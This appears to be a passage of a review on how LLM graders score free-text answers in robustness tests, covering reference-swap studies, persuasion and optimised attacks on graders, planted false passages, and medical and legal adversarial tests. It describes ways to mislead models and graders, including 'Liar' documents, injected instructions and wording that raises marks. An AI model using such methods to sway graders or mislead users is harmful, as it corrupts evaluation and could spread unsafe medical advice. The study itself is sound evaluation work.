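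Hedging could also bias a verdict in either direction. Zhou and colleagues found a preference for confident answers, which suggests that a grader might fail a correct but cautious answer. Graders can also miss errors in hedged answers. Selvam and Ghosh's graders flagged an error in 84.6% of verdicts on answers that only repeated the planted claim, but in 66.7% of verdicts on answers that gave both the false claim and the true one. They also flagged an error in 46 of 51 verdicts on answers that reported conflicting evidence without adopting the planted claim. Those flags may have been right, because the original passages didn't conflict, but a tester who counts such answers as abstentions would need a separate label for them.

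The table shows how much this could matter for a hypothetical system whose true accuracy falls 20 points, from 90% with clean context to 70% under attack. With clean context, the grader's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 90%, so measured accuracy is 86.5%.

| Grader on attacked answers | Measured accuracy under attack | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as on clean answers | 69.5% | 17 points |
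| Fails more correct answers because they hedge (sensitivity 85%) | 62.5% | 24 points |
| Passes more wrong answers because they hedge (specificity 70%) | 75.5% | 11 points |

Citations and formatting could have similar effects if a defence makes the system list its sources or use headings. These effects would probably be small for clearly wrong answers and larger for incomplete ones.

Self-preference is less of a concern when testers compare one system with and without an attack, because the same model writes both sets of answers and much of the effect should cancel out. It could matter more when they compare several systems and one uses the same model as the grader. Bias from labels is easier to avoid. Testers can omit from the grader's prompt which model wrote an answer, whether a defence was on and whether the context was under attack, because grading doesn't require this information.

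## Can a grader's own beliefs or the answer's wording override the reference answer?

A grader is supposed to accept or reject answers based on the reference answer. It could still fail an answer that matches the reference, or pass one that doesn't, if the reference contradicts what the grader learned in training or if the answer contains text that sways the verdict.

### Swapping the reference answer

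Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave graders references that contradicted the graders' own knowledge. The team added a false reference to each of 3,452 questions from four collections. For the number of University of California campuses, for example, the original reference is 10 and a false one is 126. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference.

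Each question therefore has four combinations of reference and answer. If the reference is 10, the grader should pass "There are 10 campuses" and fail "There are 126 campuses". If the reference is 126, it should do the opposite, because its task is to mark agreement with the reference. The team measured each grader's vulnerability as

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

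The false references came mainly from two kinds of swap. A random swap replaces the correct answer with an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 invented and none of the 13 graders accepted as true. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science exam questions on which most graders had their largest gaps.

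| Grader | Random swap, original → swapped | Plausible swap, original → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

GPT-4o lost 48.7 points under random swaps. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that all the graders had substantial drops. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Qwen2.5 32B had a bigger gap on SciQ than the 7B version. Built-in reasoning helped the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a lot but only reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's gap from 44 to 40 points.

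Graders with similar accuracy can make quite different errors. The next table shows the share of answers that each of four graders passed when the SciQ reference was randomly swapped.

| Grader | Answers matching the swapped reference (should be 100%) | Answers matching the original reference (should be 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
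| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to be true and also match the reference. The small Qwen3 model passed most true answers and most answers that matched the reference, as if either condition were enough. Llama passed true answers more often than answers that matched the reference. GPT-5 nearly always passed answers that matched the reference, and most of its few errors were passing true answers that didn't match.

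### Is prior knowledge the cause?

Lee and colleagues ran three further comparisons, which suggest that graders fail this test because of prior knowledge rather than because the swapped references are odd. One of those references names the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

In the first test, the grader's own answer replaced the original reference on questions where the two differed. The accuracy gap almost disappeared, so graders can follow a changed reference when it matches their own answer. This doesn't fully rule out the oddness of other replacement references as a cause of the gap, because a grader's own answers are usually plausible.

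In the second, more helpful comparison, the team replaced people's names with those of either very famous or little-known people, so that both kinds of reference were arbitrary. The gap was larger with famous people. A grader probably has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule out that he played the Elephant Man, but little information about an obscure person.

The gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

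*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when 13 graders judged whether user requests were safe. Explanations of recent slang improved the verdicts, since the graders had no strong prior about what the new words meant, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. But the graders rarely changed a verdict when the instructions redefined what counted as unsafe. The graders included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so GPT-5's good result with swapped references may not extend to every instruction that conflicts with a model's training.

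### Can a better prompt fix it?

Lee and colleagues tried several grading prompts with GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy gap on SciQ, in points.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Shown examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Same, with a majority vote over several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |
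| Prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues | 74.3 | 44.0 |

The explicit instruction to rely on the reference narrowed the gap on all four collections but never closed it. Asking for reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps but widened it for random swaps on three of the four collections. The team read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had used its own knowledge in all of them. In the Mowgli case, its output stated that the answer repeated the reference, then marked the answer wrong on the grounds that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

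The choice of grader mattered far more than the prompt. GPT-5 with the standard prompt had a gap of 2.3 points on SciQ under random swaps, while GPT-4o with its best prompt still had a gap of 34.1 points. But the team tried the other prompts only on GPT-4o, so we don't know how much a clear instruction would help other graders.

### Which robustness tests does this affect?

The conflict matters most in tests built on invented facts, such as FaithEval, where the right answer is whatever the passage supports. Suppose a system follows the passage on 80% of questions and gives the true answer on the rest, so its correct score is 80%. A grader with GPT-4o's error rates under plausible swaps would pass 60.5% of the answers that follow the passage and 6.3% of the true ones, for a score of about 50%. With GPT-5's error rates, the score would be about 81%.

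In most robustness tests, the reference answer is true and the context is meant to elicit a false one. If the fact is well known, the grader's knowledge agrees with the reference and helps it reject that false answer. All the graders in the SciQ table were at least 91% accurate with the original references. Problems are more likely when the reference is outdated or the fact changed after the grader was trained. A grader that ignores an outdated reference may be right about the world, but if the fact changed after training, the grader may reject a correct answer because its knowledge is out of date.

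A grader can also err by following the reference too readily. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models marked the same answers with no solution, with the official solution and with a deliberately false one.

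Giving the models the official solution brought their marks closer to human marks, and giving them a false one moved their marks further away. The researchers conclude that the models deferred to the solution in the prompt instead of checking the physics. The false solutions barely affected how well the models ranked the answers, but this is weak evidence that the models would be reliable graders in a robustness test, because measured accuracy can change while the ranking stays the same.

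Lee and colleagues count departures from the reference as errors, while Yeadon and colleagues count following a false reference as the failure. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that recent models tend to follow the reference even when it is wrong. This makes them better suited to tests with invented facts, but makes errors in the reference answers more harmful.

A reference can also be true but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) identified 26 factually correct answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong. Graders that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders that received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

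Matches with the reference were much more trustworthy. In 624 answers, a grader using only the references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader, FactForm, that generally accepts a match with the reference. For other answers, it consults a short factual note based on Wikipedia passages. It finds these passages using only the question, so the answer's wording can't influence which evidence it retrieves.

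On 384 new answers labelled by people, FactForm gave correct answers an average score of 0.918, compared with 0.802 from a yes-or-no grader that saw only the references. It also gave wrong answers a higher average score, 0.073 compared with 0.027. If these rates stayed the same under attack, a true accuracy drop of 50 points would appear as about 42 points with FactForm and 39 with the simpler grader. FactForm would therefore measure the drop slightly better, but it is more lenient towards the wrong answers that a robustness test is meant to find.

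### Can the answer's wording raise its mark?

Chandak and colleagues left open whether a system could game a grader that has the reference answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested three simple tactics on about 3,600 exam questions. They had two models write long answers, vague answers that offered several possibilities when the model was unsure, and answers that started correctly but later contradicted themselves. Four small graders then compared the answers with the reference.

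These tactics usually lowered the average mark. The main exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest grader, which was so lenient that it passed every answer on some sets. The researchers had no human marks for these answers, so the result shows that the tactics rarely helped, but not that each mark was correct. Some of the lower marks were clearly deserved. For example, one question asked how the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion compare with those from hydrogen. The ordinary answer said they were one-ninth as long, but the vague version said only that they were shorter by a factor related to the atomic number, without giving the factor.

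The team also compared yes-or-no marking with marks from 0 to 1. For the vague answers to the harder of the two question sets, the tactic succeeded on 0% to 9% of questions with yes-or-no marking and on 13% to 49% with marks from 0 to 1. Part of the difference comes from the definition of success, which was changing a fail to a pass with yes-or-no marking but any increase with marks from 0 to 1.

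The average marks give a fairer comparison, and they don't fully support the claim that the tactics failed. With graded marking, vague answers from the weaker of the two answering models raised the average in seven of eight comparisons, though the effects were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. With yes-or-no marking, the same model's average rose in three of the eight comparisons, two of which involved Gemma. Yes-or-no marking therefore seems safer, at least with a grader that isn't already lenient.

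Two other studies found graders easier to influence. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive but irrelevant remark to wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Fourteen graders marked the solutions from 0 to 5, without a reference answer. Most marks changed by a few percent, though one very small model's average rose by half on one set of problems.

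GPT-4o's average mark rose in 14 of 42 combinations of remark and problem set and fell in the other 28. Without any persuasion, it already gave the wrong solutions between 2.6 and 3.3 out of 5, so the starting level mattered more than the remarks. But those marks also covered clarity and completeness, so a wrong solution could fairly earn some credit. Telling one grader to ignore persuasion helped only partly, and asking it to explain its reasoning tended to make the effect worse.

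Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested stronger attacks, including some that a program had optimised to raise the mark. In one test, graders compared a deliberately poor answer with the reference answer, which was presented as an ordinary competitor. On average across three attacks and four graders, they failed to choose the reference in about 70% of comparisons for text summaries and 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. These figures include any mistakes the graders would have made without an attack. Average failure rates in mathematics also varied by grader, from 7% for one small model to 60% for another.

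| Study | Labelled reference in the prompt? | Task | Strength of the attempt | Effect on the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatore and colleagues | Yes | Exam questions | Simple, fixed tactics | Usually lower marks |
| Hwang and colleagues | No | Mathematics | Fixed persuasive remarks | Mostly changes of a few percent, up or down |
| Li and colleagues | No | Eight tasks, from translation to mathematics | Fixed texts and optimised attacks | Often large, but smaller for tasks with a checkable answer |

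The three studies' findings are consistent if a grader is harder to sway when it has a specific answer to look for. Without a reference, it must judge quality for itself, and irrelevant text can affect that judgement more easily in a task such as summarisation. But the studies also differ in their graders, marking scales and attacks. None of them isolated the effect of showing the grader the reference, so we can't say how much protection the reference gives. Khatore and colleagues used the same fixed prompts for every question and recommend testing attacks that adapt to the grader.

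In a robustness test, the adversarial context targets the system that answers, and that system normally has no reason to influence the grader. But text from the context can still reach the grader if the system repeats it. For example, an injected instruction copied into the answer could affect the verdict even if it failed to change the answer itself. Testers can check for this by reviewing a sample of the answers that repeat long stretches of the planted text. Requiring short answers also leaves less room for such text.

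### Should the grader see the source?

A grader needs the document to check whether an answer is faithful to it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that was asked the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. A grader that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the grader was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

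The three researchers, from the company Hosho, also compared three graders with and without the source document on 1,100 claims. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance. Without the document, the graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so a better model didn't make up for the missing document.

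Whether a reference answer can replace the source depends on the task. The table shows the balanced accuracy of one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions with one correct answer and on sentences from news summaries.

| Shown to the grader | Single-answer questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
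| Both | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

On the questions, the reference was more useful than the source, and the source added nothing once the grader had the reference. Part of this advantage arises because the correct answers in this dataset repeat the reference. On the summaries, adding a good human-written summary as a reference undid most of the benefit of the source. The share of correct sentences that the grader flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries, so a true sentence missing from it looks unsupported.

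When a free-text question calls for an explanation or advice, a single reference answer may therefore lead the grader to penalise other good answers. A list of required facts, like the rubrics Cheng and colleagues used, avoids treating one wording or selection of points as the only correct one.

In a separate test, the grader saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text but raised slightly more false alarms. Burying the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

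Access to the source doesn't guarantee good grading either. In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) had four open-weight models mark scientific answers against nine criteria, giving them the abstracts on which the answers were based. The models' grading was unreliable on answers that had been deliberately corrupted, which the researchers attribute partly to a tendency to mark favourably.

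A grader that has neither the source nor a reference answer may judge answers against its own beliefs. Without the source, the grader in the study by Kumar and colleagues flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question may have led the grader to come up with its own answer and reject anything different. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

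*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a method that deliberately uses this effect by having the grader answer the question before marking. Graders that answered correctly became better at spotting wrong answers, but those that answered wrongly did worse because they penalised correct answers.

### What if the source is false?

The advice to show the grader the source assumes that the source is true. In a robustness test, the source may be a false text that the testers planted. If that text gives "vitamin D" as the answer to the scurvy question, a grader that checks whether the source supports each answer should pass "vitamin D" and fail "vitamin C". This follows the grading rule, but it rewards the system for accepting the false claim.

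A grader that checks whether the planted passage supports an answer can make a good defence look harmful. Suppose a system repeats the planted claim on 50% of questions without a defence and 10% with one, and otherwise answers correctly. The defence raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%, but the grader would report a fall from 50% to 10%. If the context also contains true passages, the grader might find support for both the correct answer and the planted claim, and pass both.

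There is little direct evidence on how far a planted passage misleads a grader that also has the true reference. The false solutions in the study by Yeadon and colleagues come closest, but they replaced the reference instead of appearing alongside it. Kumar and colleagues tested a wrong source, but it was the source for another question. There were 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source and 7.5 with the right one. A planted passage should instead reduce alarms when an answer repeats its false claim, because the passage supports that claim.

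Testers could measure the effect with saved answers that people have already marked. They would grade each answer twice with the same reference and prompt, once with the planted passage and once without it. If the grader passes more wrong answers when the passage is included, the passage is misleading it. Until someone runs this comparison, it is safer to leave the passage out unless the verdict depends on it.

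| What the tester wants to know | What the grader needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer true? | Question, answer, true reference | The planted passage |
| Does the answer endorse the target? | Question, answer, target labelled as false | The planted passage |
| Is the answer faithful to the supplied text? | Question, answer, supplied text | A reference based on outside facts |

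Yu and colleagues used a similar design for endorsement. Their human annotators saw only the question, the known false claim and the answer.

Sometimes the grader needs the misleading text to understand the answer. In a long conversation, a system may reply "Yes, as I said earlier". *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) planted false statements in a conversation's history and gave the grader that history, along with the true fact and the planted claim. It told the grader that the researchers had inserted a false answer and asked whether the system adopted it. Identifying the false statement is better than presenting the history without comment, because the grader doesn't have to work out which statement is false.

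If the reference may be incomplete, the grader could also use independent evidence, as FactForm does. That evidence must come from a collection the attack hasn't altered. A search of the poisoned collection could return the planted passage, which the grader would then treat as confirming the false answer.

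## How have robustness tests in medicine and law scored free-text answers?

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 robustness tests published by September 2025. About half of them (17) used open questions, and 10 used multiple-choice questions. Experts assessed the answers in 11 of the 17 tests with open questions, although in two of these their specialty didn't match the subject of the test. Four of the other six involved no experts at all. When experts don't assess the answers, how well a score reflects an answer's safety depends on which part of the answer is scored.

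### Health answers reduced to a stance

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether treatments work, for example whether the drug Dupixent can treat eczema. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about general health. For each question, human assessors had already labelled some web documents as helpful (correct and credible) and others as harmful (contradicting the medical consensus).

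The researchers added six kinds of adversarial document written by language models. For example, a "Rewriter" document restyles a harmful one, a "Fact Inversion" document reverses the claims in a helpful one, and a "Liar" document is written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. In the main experiment, a model received one document or none.

Gemini 2.0 Flash then labeled each answer by whether it said the treatment works. An answer counted as correct if this label matched the medical evidence. The table shows accuracy on neutrally worded questions, with 95% intervals for GPT-4.1 and the range of scores across all six models.

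| Document | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, six models | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% (72.7–100.0) | 86.3–95.3% | 88.9% (74.1–100.0) | 63.0–88.9% |
| Helpful | 95.3% (92.2–97.9) | 91.2–95.3% | 98.2% (96.5–99.6) | 92.6–98.7% |
| Harmful | 70.3% (62.0–78.5) | 57.9–80.2% | 37.7% (30.9–45.1) | 33.7–43.4% |
| Rewriter | 86.0% (80.8–90.7) | 68.5–90.7% | 60.7% (54.6–66.8) | 52.4–60.7% |
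| Fact Inversion | 78.8% (73.1–84.5) | 64.3–82.9% | 34.5% (28.4–40.6) | 27.9–38.0% |
| Liar | 19.2% (14.0–24.9) | 14.5–31.1% | 4.4% (1.7–7.0) | 0.4–4.4% |

A single Liar document made every model answer nearly all the general health questions wrong. GPT-5, the newest of the six, scored 2.6% (0.9–4.8). The models resisted false text about COVID-19 better, perhaps because their developers had paid more attention to that subject in training. In both collections, though, every model did better with the adversarial Rewriter documents than with ordinary harmful documents written by people.

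The wording of the question also affected accuracy. A user might presuppose the right answer ("My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema") or doubt it. Without any document, GPT-4.1 got 92.5% (81.5–100.0) of the general health questions right when the user presupposed the right answer, and 66.7% (48.1–85.2) when the user presupposed the wrong one. Amirshahi and colleagues report that, for all models and collections, accuracy was highest when the user was right, lower on neutral questions and lowest when the user was wrong, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, with helpful documents on COVID-19, GPT-5 scored 86.0% when the user was right, 94.8% on neutral questions and 95.8% when the user was wrong.

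Adding a helpful document partly restored scores. On general health questions that presupposed the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% (0.4–3.5) with only a Liar document. With both documents, it scored 39.1% (33.3–45.0) or 45.0% (39.1–50.8), depending on which came first.

In a more realistic test, a ranking program chose ten passages for each question, and on average more than nine of them were adversarial. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 24.9% of neutral COVID-19 questions and 13.0% of neutral general health questions. These percentages fit tests of only 16 and 23 questions, respectively, so 13.0% would be three correct answers out of 23.

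The intervals in the table are also too narrow as estimates of how a model would do on new questions. The 175 harmful documents on general health belong to only 27 questions, and a model misled by one document will probably also err with the next document on the same question. If results for the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for GPT-4.1 with harmful documents would widen from 31–45% to roughly 24–51%.

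### What the stance label can support

To check the grader, Amirshahi and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, classify all the answers again. The two models' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.90 on COVID-19 and 0.82 on general health, which the researchers take as a sign that the labels are reliable. But this does not show that clinicians would agree with the labels, since both models may misclassify the same answers in the same way.

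If there are two possible stances and each grading model assigns them about equally often, a kappa of 0.82 means that the two grading models disagree on about 9% of answers. One of them must be wrong each time, so a difference of a few points between two tested models is only weak evidence of a real difference.

The large effects are much less likely to come from grading errors. If the grader's error rates are the same in two conditions, its errors shrink the difference between them, so they can't explain a fall from 98% with helpful documents to 4% with Liar documents. The effect of the user's wording is less certain, because wording can change the form of the answer. A user who asks how a treatment works may get an explanation of the mechanism with no explicit verdict, which makes the stance harder to classify. The researchers report kappa for each collection but not for each wording.

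A stance label also leaves out most of what could hurt a patient. The answer "Yes, Dupixent treats eczema, and you can double the dose if the itching gets worse" has the right stance and gets full marks. So does an answer that correctly dismisses a useless remedy and then tells the patient to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Wrong dosages, missing warnings and dangerous drug combinations don't affect the score unless they change the stance.

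The label can also be too harsh. "The evidence is unclear, so ask your doctor" matches neither stance, so it counts as a failure unless the grader assigns it a side. Yet it is usually safer in a clinic than a confident wrong answer. Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that automatic classifiers may miss subtle errors and risks, and recommend adding human annotators. Their results are good evidence that false documents can reverse a model's position on a treatment, but don't show how often the resulting advice was safe.

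### Exact match and a model grader in one biomedical test

An earlier test used both exact match and a model grader. Bondarenko and Viehweger (2024), in *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering*, took 1,350 yes-no questions and 1,050 free-form questions from a collection written by biomedical experts. Four models answered them without context, with correct excerpts from research abstracts, and with false versions of those excerpts. Each model also wrote false versions of the excerpts.

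The models had to answer yes-no questions with one word, so exact match was a sensible way to score them. They could answer free-form questions in up to five sentences, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the expert's. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four tested models, so it graded its own answers as well as the other three models'.

The next table gives the reported results, averaged over both kinds of question. Drops are in percentage points.

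| Model | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with correct context | Accuracy under attack | Drop from no context | Drop from correct context | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.2% | 80.0% | 17.4% | 40.8 | 62.6 | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.1% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 44.0 | 60.3 | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.1% | 80.2% | 17.0% | 48.1 | 63.2 | 61.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.2% | 78.0% | 15.7% | 38.5 | 62.3 | 63.6% |

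GPT-4o-mini looks most robust by accuracy under attack, Mixtral by the drop from accuracy without context, and Llama by attack success rate. Mixtral has the lowest accuracy under attack, and its drop is small because its accuracy without context was also the lowest. With correct context, the four models' accuracies are within about 2 points of each other, and GPT-4o-mini has the smallest drop from that level. The models lost similar shares of their accuracy without context, from 70% for GPT-4o-mini to 74% for Llama.

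Llama's lead on attack success rate seems to be an arithmetic mistake. The study's detailed figures average 63.8% for Llama, not the reported 61.8%, which would put Gemma first with the lowest rate, 62.7%.

A more serious problem is that the detailed figures are inconsistent. The study defines a successful attack as one that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Mixtral answered 71.5% of the yes-no questions correctly without context, so attacks could succeed on at most 71.5% of all questions, yet the table gives a success rate of 83.4% for Llama's attacks on it. If the rate is instead a share of the initially right answers, it should be at least 94%, because the same table puts Mixtral's accuracy under this attack at 4.0%.

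The yes-no figures become possible if the table's rows, not its columns, show the model under attack. On that reading, Llama's average accuracy under attack would be 4% instead of 17%, and Gemma's would be 28%. The free-form success rates don't fit the definition on either reading. We therefore wouldn't rely on any of these rankings of the models. However we read the table, a weak model can show a small drop because it started low.

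Nor can the two kinds of question tell us which scoring rule is better. With correct context, the models scored about 95% on yes-no questions under exact match and 61% to 65% on free-form questions under the model grader. The grader may have been too strict, but several other things changed along with the scoring rule:

- The questions were different, and the free-form ones may have been harder.
- A model can guess half of the yes-no answers correctly, but it can rarely guess a free-form answer.
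- A five-sentence answer has more room for an error or omission than a single word.
- The false context for a yes-no question always pushed the opposite answer, while a model invented the wrong answer for each free-form question.

A fair comparison would apply both rules to the same free-form answers and check the disagreements by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did with substring match and a model grader.

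### Fabricated details and altered reports

Some medical tests score whether a model adopts a false detail, so they don't need a single correct answer. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put fabricated details into patient descriptions and counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A prompt meant to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

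This rule is close to grading endorsement, which was easier than grading correctness in earlier comparisons. However, it does not measure harm. A response that discusses an invented blood test counts as a hallucination even if it recommends the right treatment, while a response that ignores the test is not counted even if it recommends a dangerous dose.

Omar and colleagues later tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the models had to detect misinformation in a recommendation and identify a logical fallacy. A model that can spot a false claim when asked to look for one might still repeat it when asked for advice, so detection scores may overstate robustness in ordinary use. Physicians validated 300 of the simulated patient cases, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune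 to medical misinformation*, but that doesn't show whether the models' answers were scored correctly.

Scoring radiology summaries by their findings preserves more medical detail than a stance label does. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tests how models summarise altered radiology reports for patients. GPT-5 first listed the findings in the original and altered reports, recording the condition, location, severity and certainty of each. It then used these lists in a separate step to compare the summaries, and marked on a three-point scale whether the new summary reflected the alteration. A change from "mild" to "severe" would count even though the diagnosis stays the same.

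This test gives a model credit for following the altered text, whereas Amirshahi and colleagues count following a false document as a failure, so the two tests' "robustness" scores aren't comparable.

Another way to track harm is to report the most dangerous cases separately, as *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025) does for simulated conversations with patients. Injected instructions succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations overall, and in 33 of the 36 that carried an extremely high risk of harm, such as those involving drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. A defence that stopped only the less dangerous attacks would lower the overall success rate but not the rate for the extremely high-risk conversations.

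Physicians have checked the model graders in some medical tests, with mixed results. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with two physicians on 186 of 200 responses that might have revealed private patient information. A fixed rule that searched for text patterns and medical terms agreed with them on 162. Rules like this can therefore do fairly well when the failure is printing certain information, because a system can leak information without endorsing it.

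False medical claims were harder to judge in the same study, where a GPT-based grader reached a kappa of 0.64 with physicians' labels and a Claude-based grader only 0.37. Graders can also be far too strict. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main grader rated 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while most of the physicians considered only 6.7% unsafe.

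### A legal test with fixed answers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, used multiple-choice questions instead of free-text answers. Five models read the facts of Chinese criminal cases and chose one of four crimes, replying only with its number. The three wrong options were crimes that legal professionals easily confuse with the correct one, taken from lists that ten law graduate students had helped compile. An answer scored 1 if it matched the correct number and 0 otherwise.

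The researchers then added misleading legal material, such as the statute for a wrong option or a sentence saying that someone thought the defendant had committed that crime. The table shows accuracy on a set of 3,323 cases for three of the models, including Farui, a model built for legal work.

| Added text | Farui | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.9% | 67.1% |
| Statute for a wrong option | 82.4% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
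| Legal elements of a similar crime | 74.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| A pupil's wrong opinion | 74.3% | 42.3% | 54.7% |
| A lawyer's or judge's wrong opinion | 55.5–66.0% | 37.9–38.8% | 47.8–52.8% |

Hu and colleagues also report the performance drop ratio, which is the share of clean accuracy lost under attack. Farui's fall from 84.9% to 55.5% is a drop of 29 percentage points and a ratio of 35%. Neither figure adjusts for guessing, which would give 25% accuracy. Llama's lowest score, 37.9%, is only about 13 points above that.

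Because the answer is a number, the scoring is transparent and no grader can misread the answer, but the test covers only a small part of legal work. A lawyer who asks a system about a case needs to know which law applies, how it fits the facts and how certain the conclusion is. The system could cite a statute that doesn't exist, apply the law of the wrong country or give a weak argument for the right crime without lowering its score in *J&H*.

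The scoring also limits what we can conclude about reasoning. Hu and colleagues infer that models can't reliably apply legal logic, but because the models returned only a number, the results show that the added text changed their choice, not why. Some of the added text could also have changed the best answer, because the researchers inserted the elements of a similar crime directly after the facts of the case, where a reader might take them for further facts. Legal experts annotated the material to keep the correct crime the same, but scoring against a fixed answer can't detect cases where this failed.

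### False premises in health, finance and law

In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) scored free-text answers about health, finance and law. They wrote 200 health questions and 100 each on finance and law. Each question confidently states something false before asking for information, so a good answer has to correct the premise.

GPT-5-mini graded each response using the true fact, the false premise and the question. It judged whether a reader would recognise from the response that the premise was false. An implicit correction was enough, but a response that ignored the premise failed. The team combined this grading with manual review.

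The score shows only whether the model corrected one false statement, not whether its advice was sound. If a user claims that bond prices rise when interest rates rise and asks how to invest, a response that corrects the claim would pass even if it then recommended putting all the user's savings into a single company's bonds. The finance questions cover general knowledge, such as inflation, investment risk and market efficiency, so scores on them are weak evidence of how a system would handle a false figure in a company's accounts.

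The facts for the legal questions come from accepted answers on Law Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site. Szelestey and colleagues point out that whether a legal statement is true can depend heavily on the jurisdiction. The basic questions avoid this problem by using general principles, but the advanced ones need specialised knowledge. A grader that sees only a reference fact from one country may fail an answer that is right in another.

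The best model, Qwen3 80B, corrected the false premise in 94.7% of cases on average across the three fields. This excludes "meaningless" responses, such as empty or cut-off ones. The researchers removed the affected questions for every model, which keeps the comparison fair. But if a false premise makes a model more likely to return nothing useful, removing those questions makes it look more robust than it is. The samples are also small for comparing strong models. With 100 questions each in finance and law, a score of 95% in either field has a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98%.

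## How closely do model graders agree with doctors and lawyers?

A rubric can cover much more of a medical answer than a stance label can. The main example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a model marks which criteria an answer meets.

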